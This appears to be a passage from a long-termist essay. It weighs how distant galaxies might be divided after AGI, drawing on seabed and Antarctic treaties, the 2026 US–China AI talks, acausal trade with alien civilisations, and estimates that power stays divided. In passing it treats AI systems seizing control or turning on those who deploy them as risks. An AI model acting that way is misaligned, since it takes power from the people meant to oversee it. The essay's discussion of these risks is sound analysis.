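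The seabed is a closer test because it has a rule for sharing. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made minerals beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. A company that wants to mine has to propose an area large enough for two operations, and an international authority can reserve either half for itself and developing countries. The company therefore has a reason to make both halves equally good. The United States objected to other parts of the scheme and never joined, even after a 1994 agreement weakened those parts. In 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the international seabed under American law.

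These agreements lasted longest when nobody strong enough to break them had much to gain by doing so. This is discouraging for a treaty on sharing galaxies, because the gain from breaking it could be larger than in any of these cases. The Antarctic inspections and the seabed rule would still be useful models for parties that had found a way to enforce their agreement.

### The agreements of September 2026

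The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about dividing resources or power. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the result of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. On 25 September, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the following day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had given them modest advice beforehand, urging them to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

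Four days after that announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

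Neither agreement allocates profits, computing power, votes or space to anyone. The incident channel could help with a later deal, because governments that learn to report accidents to each other may find it easier to accept inspections. Auditors could make it harder for a company to hide a decisive lead. In November, Forethought was still discussing a US–China "grand bargain" as a future possibility, one that America's lead in rockets might shape even if no space race took place.

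### People who are not at the table

A division between Washington and Beijing would help people with unusual moral views only if the two governments shared what they received. In Forethought's auction model, if bodhisattvas and their rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, the bodhisattvas' expected share is about 0.02% with two rulers and 0.01% with one. If each government instead gave every citizen an equal, tradable claim to the stars, that share could be around 50%. How each country distributes its portion therefore matters far more than whether the two countries split the total 50–50 or 80–20.

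Giving everyone a claim is not enough if people sell too soon. In the 1990s, Russia gave all its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing, letting a later AI cancel badly conceived deals, or limiting how much anyone can trade away early, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim.

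Such a limit would protect the careless, but it could also hurt the bodhisattvas, the minority that trade is supposed to help. If easygoers could never sell more than 10% of their claims to distant galaxies, bodhisattvas and rivals would have only that 10% to buy. The bodhisattvas' share would fall from about 50% to about 5%. A temporary limit would avoid this if the galaxies stayed unassigned until it ended.

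Small groups could make some deals early. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that her moral view will prove correct, and that resources would do 100 times as much good if it does than if it doesn't. She could promise to pay other people if her view proves wrong, in return for payment if it proves right. In a large market at fair odds, this would make her expected impact about nine times as large. The gain can never exceed ten times, because fair odds on a 10% chance multiply her resources by at most ten. She and the others would need a trusted judge, perhaps a future AI, to decide which view was correct. They would also need enforceable contracts, and courts generally will not enforce a promise to hand over income from stars that may never be distributed.

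A treaty between great powers could also make outsiders worse off. The two governments might agree to keep everyone else out of space, or to ban uses of distant galaxies that both find distasteful, such as creating digital minds. If AI enforced the ban, it might never end. MacAskill proposes making major agreements temporary, as Intelsat's first ones were, and Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should expire after 19 years. But an expiry date also allows the stronger side to demand new terms. If a leader's chance of winning had risen to 99% by the time a deal giving it an 80% share expired, it could insist on 89% or 98%. The parties could avoid some of this by making ownership permanent and letting only the rules on how property is used expire.

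Countries that make essential chip equipment can demand a place in the negotiations while the great powers still need that equipment, but a moral minority scattered across many countries has nothing comparable to withhold. It might persuade one of the negotiators to insist on individual claims and freedom of use, but only before the two governments settle their terms.

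## Trade with other civilizations as a way round a single ruler

If one ruler gains control of every reachable galaxy, people on Earth with correct values will have nothing to bargain with. But the universe may contain other civilisations, and some may have correct values and enough resources to make the ruler an offer. They could trade with him in the ordinary way once their territories met. Acausal trade, a stranger proposal, would let him cooperate with civilisations he can never contact.

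### When expanding civilisations would meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how long humanity's descendants might wait to meet another civilisation. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand in every direction at a steady speed, visibly change the space they control and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model's three unknowns are how often such civilisations arise, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of a new one rises with time.

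The estimate of how steeply the chance rises comes from the history of life on Earth. Evolution seems to have needed several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most advanced life should then appear around stars that last much longer than the Sun, which makes humans look surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues suggest this is because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that arises in empty space must arise early.

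They infer the speed from the fact that astronomers see no such civilisations. Suppose one starts a billion light years away and expands at three-quarters of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light arrives after a billion years and its ships about 330 million years later, which leaves only a short period when anyone could see it coming. At a tenth of the speed of light, that period would last nine billion years. The lack of sightings therefore suggests that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand fast.

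On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Most galaxies are small, so this equals about 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways.

A weak point is the assumption that expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without harvesting energy on a scale that astronomers could notice. Hanson and colleagues accept that, in this case, we could infer nothing about the speed of expansion from the empty sky. Neighbours could then be slower than they estimate, and take longer to meet. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if Earth's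 life died out. If he is right, a ruler of Earth would have about an even chance of ever having neighbours.

### What neighbours could exchange

The grabby model doesn't specify whether civilisations would fight or keep peaceful borders when they met. If defenders have the advantage, peace is more likely, and the ruler would again face parties he couldn't overpower.

Moving matter between galaxies would rarely be worthwhile, but sending information takes little energy. A neighbour could offer scientific discoveries, works of art, designs for new kinds of minds or better moral arguments. The two sides could also agree on a border and stop racing for the galaxies between them. Each could also promise not to do certain things in its own territory, such as creating minds that suffer. A ruler who wanted only a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way might give a neighbour most of his other galaxies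 in return for a promise never to attack.

As among settlers from Earth, borders would be easier to enforce than promises about what happens deep inside a territory, but news of a violation would take far longer to arrive. If a promise is broken 500 million light years from the nearest border, the victim learns of it 500 million years later. Each side could station AI inspectors throughout the other's territory, but they would need the power to act on the spot, and few rulers would welcome armed foreign inspectors.

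A civilisation might also try to influence others before meeting them. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, an informal proposal, suggests that humanity broadcast a pledge to act against any expanding AI that doesn't share its creators' values. The pledge would give any AI that heard and believed it a reason to behave better. But the signal might not reach anyone in time, and a ruler on Earth could later ignore the pledge. The proposal's author admits that its feasibility is questionable.

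The trade could still be worthwhile after the long wait. The longest-lived stars last about 20 trillion years, so a ruler who had not yet decided how to use his galaxies could still have nearly everything to offer after a billion years. He would have much less to offer if he had committed them all within a few decades of taking power.

Who the neighbours are matters more. Suppose the ruler borders on 15 other civilisations, each under a single ruler, and 1 in 10,000 rulers is a bodhisattva. The chance that at least one neighbour is a bodhisattva is only 0.15%. If each neighbouring civilisation instead contained 10,000 powerholders with independent values, several of them would almost certainly be bodhisattvas. Ordinary trade between civilisations could therefore bring correct values to a territory that had lost them, but probably only if power had stayed divided elsewhere.

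### Cooperation without contact

Civilisations can trade acausally without sharing a border or exchanging messages. In a simple example, two civilisations can never affect each other. One wants as many happy minds as possible, the other wants great art, and both care about these things wherever they exist. The first has already used its best resources well, so its last few galaxies would add only 1 unit of what it wants. Filling them with art instead would be worth 10 units to the second civilisation. The second faces the same choice in reverse. The table shows how the first civilisation fares by its own values.

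| | The second helps | The second does not help |
|---|---|---|
| The first helps | +9 | −1 |
| The first does not help | +10 | 0 |

The first is 1 unit better off keeping its galaxies for itself, whatever the second does. But if both reason this way, each gets 0 when it could have had 9.

Now suppose the two think so similarly that each is 80% likely to make the same choice as the other. If the first helps, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If it doesn't, it can expect 0.2 × 10 = 2. Its choice doesn't cause the second to do anything, but it is strong evidence of what the second will do, because they reach their decisions by similar reasoning. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) describes this as a kind of "influence" over similar agents who never observe one's behaviour.

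Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, sets out the idea most fully. He starts from a game devised by the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, whether to take $5 or to give $2 to each of the other 19. Each ends up with $5 if everybody takes the money and $38 if everybody gives. Hofstadter argued that people who know they reason alike should give, and called this superrationality. Oesterheld applies it to civilisations scattered across a very large universe. Most writers now call his proposal evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

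ECL doesn't require a civilisation that receives help to return it. Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft* that a civilisation may help one that can do nothing for it, because this makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help it in turn. According to *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, ECL also doesn't require anyone to check that others cooperated, whereas in older versions of acausal trade each side usually wants to verify the other's behaviour.

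### What the trade requires

A single ruler could trade with other civilisations only if the universe is large enough to contain many that think about such choices. Several theories in physics suggest that it is. If space is flat and has a simple shape, for example, it is infinite. Some theories of the Big Bang also imply a vast number of other universes.

A participant must then accept a decision theory that evaluates a choice by what it reveals about others as well as by what it causes. Evidential decision theory does this by recommending the act that the participant would most like to learn it had chosen. Other theories reach similar conclusions for different reasons.

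Participants must reason alike about cooperation but want different things, since agents with the same goals would have little to trade. Oesterheld thinks this combination is common because agents can share a decision theory, which is a method for pursuing goals, without sharing goals. He imagines Hofstadter's game played by 20 sadists for hours of torture instead of dollars, and they too would do best by cooperating. A cruel ruler could therefore accept this argument, and a kind ruler might find that some of his distant partners wanted cruelty.

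They must also be able to work out roughly what others value. Evolution offers some clues, since it probably shaped most civilisations or the beings who built them. But value may be fragile, meaning that a small mistake ruins the result. For example, a world that satisfied every human wish except the wish for variety might repeat one pleasant experience for ever. Oesterheld replies that a helper need not satisfy one particular set of values. If the values of civilisations lie close together, a gift that narrowly misses one set will probably suit another, but if they are scattered far apart, most such gifts will benefit no one. He would leave the detailed guesses to future superintelligent AI.

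Finally, each side must care about distant events that others can change, and must gain from the exchange. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Every ton that one uses for the other's goal is a ton they can't use for their own, so neither can gain from trading, however similarly they think. Rulers with linear values would often be in this position.

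### Larger universes and the cosmic host

Some writers think influence over other universes could matter far more than anything in this one. Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that much larger universes might contain simulations of ours. A future superintelligence could spend some of its resources searching for such universes and working out how its decisions affect them. Dai also argues that a total utilitarian should act as if they had agreed in advance to give up influence here in exchange for influence in universes with far more resources.

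He warns that this would take great philosophical skill. No experiment could show whether the reasoning was right, and one mistake could waste more value than this universe can hold. Some who answer Forethought's case for divided power with acausal trade also worry that competition would derail the reflection needed to trade this way well.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) thinks that a "cosmic host" may already have set the rules for trade between civilisations. The host is whatever being or group has the dominant preferences at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligent AI systems, the makers of a simulation that contains humanity, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because it could arise in so many ways. Its members might agree on norms by modelling one another's choices, even if they never met.

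A ruler could have selfish reasons to follow these norms. For instance, if he lived in a simulation, its makers could reward or punish him. He could also have moral reasons, since beings much wiser than humans might know more about right and wrong. He could then learn correct values even if nobody on Earth already held them. Bostrom describes a good "cosmic citizen" as modest and cooperative, free to use part of its resources for its own purposes while respecting the interests of others.

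Bostrom's essay is a draft, and he doesn't claim to know what the norms are. He lists several ways the host might count votes, including one vote per civilisation, one per unit of energy, and more votes for the powerful. Under the last, the norms might reflect only the values of whoever had conquered the most. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's whole account depends on poorly supported assumptions about what aliens and superintelligent AI would want and whether they would think alike.

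Other work concerns what people should do now. Finnveden concludes in *Implications of ECL* that people should care more about what other people, and aliens that evolved as humans did, want for the universe as a whole. He thinks the most important result among humans is that people who mainly want to create a good future and people who mainly want to prevent suffering should give more weight to each other's aims. Few researchers work on ECL. Some of the research took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but its *Overview* says ECL is not a current priority for the organisation.

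### Reasons for doubt

Under causal decision theory, this reasoning fails at the first step, because agents should choose by the effects of their actions, and giving galaxies to strangers in an unreachable universe would only use up galaxies. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. A ruler who was unsure might still cooperate if he weighed the stakes under each theory. In the two-civilisation example, helping gains 5 units under evidential reasoning and loses 1 under causal reasoning, so it would be the better bet if he gave the evidential view more than a one in six chance of being correct. However, it is disputed whether anyone should average over decision theories in this way.

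Even if the evidential view is right, the link between the parties' decisions may be too weak. If helping costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* when the other side does the same, Oesterheld's condition for cooperating is:

*b* × [P(other helps | I help) − P(other helps | I do not)] > *c*

In the example above, helping must make the other side's help more than 10 percentage points more likely. Oesterheld suggests that large numbers can make up for weak links between decisions. If one decision to cooperate makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it goes along with 10 million extra cooperators. But a billion civilisations also have far more wishes to satisfy. If each cooperator helps one other civilisation at random, these effects cancel out and the threshold is still 10 percentage points. It falls only if each act of help benefits many civilisations.

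DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't, so the links may also be strongest where they are least useful for trade. Suppose 1,000 civilisations share a ruler's values and another 1,000 want something else. His decision to help the second group raises the chance that each civilisation in the first group does the same by 50 percentage points, but it raises the chance that each one in the second group helps his side by only 1 point. With the costs and benefits of the earlier example, his side gives up 500 units and gets back 100, so he would do better to keep everything.

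Power may also be poorly distributed in other civilisations. Suppose every civilisation in a huge universe ends up under one ruler, and that 1 ruler in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, 1 in 10,000 is a rival, and the rest are easygoers. Without trade, bodhisattvas control 0.01% of all resources. If every easygoer divided its unwanted galaxies equally between the bodhisattvas' aims and the rivals', correct values would get about half. If only 1 in 100 easygoers did so, correct values would get about 0.5%, which is fifty times the share without trade but still a tiny part of what is possible.

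### Three kinds of ruler

A powerless minority on Earth could not make any of these trades itself, because it has no galaxies to offer. It depends entirely on the ruler's decision, and would be better off if several powerholders could act separately. If 1 powerful person in 100 would accept the case for acausal trade, there is a 99% chance that a single ruler would refuse. Among a thousand independent owners, about ten would probably accept, and they could buy more galaxies from neighbours who had no use for them. Acausal trade therefore works better alongside divided power than as a substitute for it.

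The best case is a reflective ruler who has mistaken values but cares about what happens throughout the universe. He might want every civilisation to have some beautiful art, for example. He could reserve most of his galaxies, wait for superintelligent advice and then use some of them for whatever his likely partners value. If bodhisattvas held resources elsewhere, he would have a reason to promote their values here, even though the people on Earth who shared those values could offer him nothing. Bostrom notes that human values seem fairly easy to satisfy, since people would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. If so, the ruler would lose little by giving up some galaxies. But a ruler this thoughtful might have shared power or improved his own values anyway, so trade would improve the outcome least under the wisest rulers.

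An indifferent ruler would lose almost nothing by giving up galaxies he didn't want, so even a very weak correlation could justify the gift. But he may want nothing in return. If he cares only about a comfortable life near home, a civilisation in another universe can't improve it. The fear that he is living in a simulation might persuade him to give the galaxies up, and a neighbour that eventually reached his border could offer him security. Otherwise he would probably leave the distant galaxies empty. Other civilisations might settle them in the end, but that would help only if they had better values than he did.

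Acausal trade cannot work with a ruler who has made himself unable to reconsider his refusal to trade. His choice is also evidence that similar rulers elsewhere have refused. Neighbouring civilizations could still bargain with him over borders, because he would need to avoid a damaging war with them, but he would have no reason to let them decide how he used the galaxies within his borders. If Hanson and colleagues are right about how common such neighbours are, his rule would at least stop where their territory began.

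## How likely a lasting plural order is

Much depends on whether power stays divided on Earth, even if there are other civilisations to trade with. Several people have published relevant estimates. Most of those below concern only one way a plural order could fail, and none is the probability that such an order will last.

### What the published figures estimate

Most of the figures are one person's guess. Tom Davidson gives his guess in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview about AI-enabled coups on The Cognitive Revolution. Bryan Caplan repeats his in a 2008 Econlib post. Two other figures come from groups. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024) collects forecasts on a question by the user will_aldred. The largest survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues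 questioned 272 AI experts.

| Who | What the estimate covers | Period | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A singleton, which could be a democratic world republic | No deadline | "More likely true than not" |
| MacAskill, for Forethought | A hegemon, which could be a country, a company, an allied coalition or a world government | The decades after AGI | "Reasonably likely" |
| Torges | Fewer than 25 people controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives and obeys its controllers | Superintelligence this century | 23% |
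| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI-driven centralisation of power | Five years, to 2030 | 18%, or 11% with pragmatic countermeasures |
| Davidson, in The Cognitive Revolution | An AI-enabled coup, mainly with the United States in mind | 30 years | About 10% |
| Forecasters on will_aldred's question | An AI company being a military power | Five years after AGI | 6% |
| Caplan, on Econlib | A totalitarian world government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Starting within 1,000 years | 5% |

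If there is an intelligence explosion, MacAskill expects one country or allied coalition to become far more powerful than all others, even if no small group takes over. He also thinks explosive technological progress is more likely than not once AGI exists. AI researchers seem less sure. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI.

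Rose Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours gives no figure for the probability of extreme power concentration, but describes it as "high enough to be very concerning" and "far from guaranteed".

Davidson puts the risk of an American coup at around 2% leaving AI aside, so he attributes most of his 10% estimate to AI. He declines to give a figure for the next five years, but he can't rule out a coup that soon. In his fastest scenario, AI takes over AI research within three years, a few people control superintelligence a year later, and they use it to seize power the year after that.

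The Metaculus forecast fell from 10% in January 2025, with 55 participants, to 6% that November, with 59. It is a poor guide to the chance of world domination, because a company could have a formidable private army and still be weaker than several states, and a government could dominate the world without any company becoming a military power. 80,000 Hours cites another Metaculus forecast, which gives a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030. A coup by robot soldiers would need many such weapons, so one country fielding one system is only weak evidence that a coup will follow.

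### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America.

The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they are, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

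The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation was 18% if nothing changed (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) and 11% with pragmatic efforts. When they chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

The 18% also covers outcomes much milder than somebody taking over the world. The survey's full name for this risk includes the "unfair distribution of benefits", and its examples of catastrophic harm range from a financial loss of more than $100 billion to global democratic collapse. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so a monopoly that cost the public less than a thousandth of one year's output could count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent.

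The confidence interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how likely the experts are to be right. Saeri and colleagues chose them for their knowledge of AI risks, not for a record of accurate forecasts, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. The experts also disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

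### Why the figures cannot simply be compared

The estimates use very different definitions of concentrated power. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to gain power, that they use it to severely disempower most people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A coup that collapsed after ten years would count towards Davidson's 10% but would not meet this definition. A democratic world republic, one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton, would not meet it either, because its citizens would still govern. Someone could therefore consistently think a singleton 90% likely and extreme concentration only 5% likely.

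Caplan's figure is narrow in another way, because totalitarianism is only one kind of autocracy, as 80,000 Hours points out.

The periods range from five years to more than a thousand, and an estimate for one can't be safely converted into an estimate for another. A 10% risk every 30 years would become 65% over 300 years if it stayed constant. But Davidson expects nearly all the risk to come during the transition. Once AI systems run the economy, the government and the army, they could all be built to protect the balance of power, and a coup might be impossible unless most people wanted one. On this view, a country that gets through the transition could be much safer than any democracy today.

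The estimates also treat AI takeover differently. Bostrom would count a superintelligent machine that ruled the world as a singleton. Torges assumes that AI obeys the people who control it, which excludes AI takeover. Hadshar's article covers only the concentration of power among humans, but she says in her 80,000 Hours interview that she limited it this way to keep the analysis simple, and that much the same process could leave either humans or AI systems in charge.

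Saeri and colleagues list misaligned AI as a separate risk from power centralisation. Adding the two probabilities would count some futures twice, because a single catastrophe could involve both. They did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the survey's 24 catastrophes would happen.

### Five conditions

The chance of a lasting plural order that allows moral trade can be broken down into five conditions:

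chance = *S* × [(1 − *H*) + *H* × *B*] × *D* × *V* × *F*

*S* is the chance that neither a small group nor an AI system seizes control. *H* is the chance that a hegemon emerges anyway, perhaps a democracy or an alliance, and *B* is the chance that plural rules bind that hegemon. The square bracket covers worlds with no hegemon and worlds where the hegemon has to respect other people's holdings. *D* is the chance that the arrangement lasts long enough, *V* that the owners have enough independent value systems, and *F* that they are free to use and trade what they own. Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions being met.

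The values below are illustrations and not estimates. The last column starts from the pessimistic case and changes one condition to its hopeful value.

| Condition | Hopeful | Pessimistic | Pessimistic result with this condition made hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seizure of control (*S*) | 85% | 50% | 0.5% |
| No hegemon, or a bound one | 85% | 36% | 0.7% |
| The order lasts (*D*) | 80% | 40% | 0.6% |
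| Enough value systems (*V*) | 80% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Freedom to use resources (*F*) | 80% | 40% | 0.6% |
| All five | 37% | 0.3% | |

In the pessimistic case, a small group has a 25% chance of seizing control, close to Torges's figure, and AI systems have another 25%. In the hopeful case, these chances are 10% and 5%. Both cases include a substantial chance of the hegemon MacAskill expects. In the pessimistic case, a hegemon has an 80% chance of emerging and, if it does, a 20% chance of being bound. In the hopeful case, these chances are 50% and 70%.

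The values for durability depend on how long the order has to last. It may need to last only until galaxies are settled, if owners can easily defend them after that. With a 0.5% chance of collapse each year, an order has a 78% chance of lasting 50 years. If it had to protect unsettled claims for a thousand years, its chance of lasting at the same yearly risk would be less than 1%.

A result of 37% would be the chance that people with different values are in a position to trade, not the chance of a near-best future. They would still have to make the trades, and rivals could outbid the people with correct values.

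### What changes the result most

The number of independent value systems matters most in this illustration. Switching only that condition from its pessimistic to its hopeful estimate multiplies the pessimistic result by eight, while switching any one of the others multiplies it by about two. In the hopeful case, lowering the chance of enough value systems to 10% would cut the result from 37% to under 5%.

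This ranking follows from the width of the ranges, and the range for value systems is wide because so little is known about how common correct values are. Forethought's guesses run from one person in a million to one in four. With 10,000 owners who think independently, the chance that at least one has correct values and acts on them would be anywhere from 1% to almost 100%. Conformity among the owners would lower that chance. Better evidence alone could narrow the range a great deal, and might show that the hopeful or the pessimistic estimate was right.

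Whether rules would bind a hegemon matters slightly more than whether one emerges. In the pessimistic case, lowering the chance of a hegemon from 80% to 50% would raise the result from 0.3% to 0.5%. Leaving that chance at 80% but raising the chance of binding the hegemon from 20% to 70% would raise the result to 0.6%. So someone who agrees with MacAskill that a hegemon is likely can still be fairly hopeful about trade if they expect the hegemon to accept limits on its power.

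### Why simple multiplication misleads

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. People usually estimate them separately, and the product can then be badly wrong because the conditions share causes.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and each of the five conditions has a 90% chance of being met in a slow world and a 30% chance in a fast one. The chance that all five are met is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 30%. Each condition has a 60% chance overall, but multiplying five of these gives only 8%, because it ignores that each condition met makes a slow world more likely, and therefore makes the next condition more likely to be met. After the first is met, the chance of the second rises from 60% to 75%.

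In this example, the speed of progress matters more than any single condition. The chance of a lasting plural order would be 47% if a fast world were 20% likely, and 12% if a fast world were 80% likely. Disagreement about whether AGI will lead to explosive progress may therefore explain much of the disagreement about whether power will stay divided.

A slow world would still carry some risks. Hadshar thinks a company would need a large intelligence explosion to secretly build a robot army and take over the world, but a head of state who made military AI loyal to himself would not need one. She also expects some threats to grow in a slower world, because the powerful would have more time to shape what everyone else believes.

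Some risks partly offset each other. 80,000 Hours notes that if people suspect AI systems of being misaligned, a would-be dictator may hesitate to use them in a coup, because they might turn on him. But misalignment would also make an AI takeover more likely. A forecaster who assumes the highest plausible risk of both a human coup and an AI takeover may therefore be describing an unlikely world. Countermeasures can also shift risk from one actor to another. Stricter government oversight makes it harder for a company's leaders to seize power, but it may make a coup easier for the officials who run it.

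Making a plural order last can also reduce the variety of values within it. Hadshar suggests that several powers, each ruled by a few people, might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the universe. The features that made this order stable would make it hard for anyone with other values to gain a share.

The formula also treats every condition as either met or not met, although a plural order could survive in only part of the world. In one of Davidson's scenarios, the United States avoids a coup, but a few years later Xi Jinping uses powerful AI to make his control of China permanent. The two countries then compete or strike a deal. If they divided the distant galaxies equally and American citizens could own and trade their half, moral trade could still determine how that half is used.
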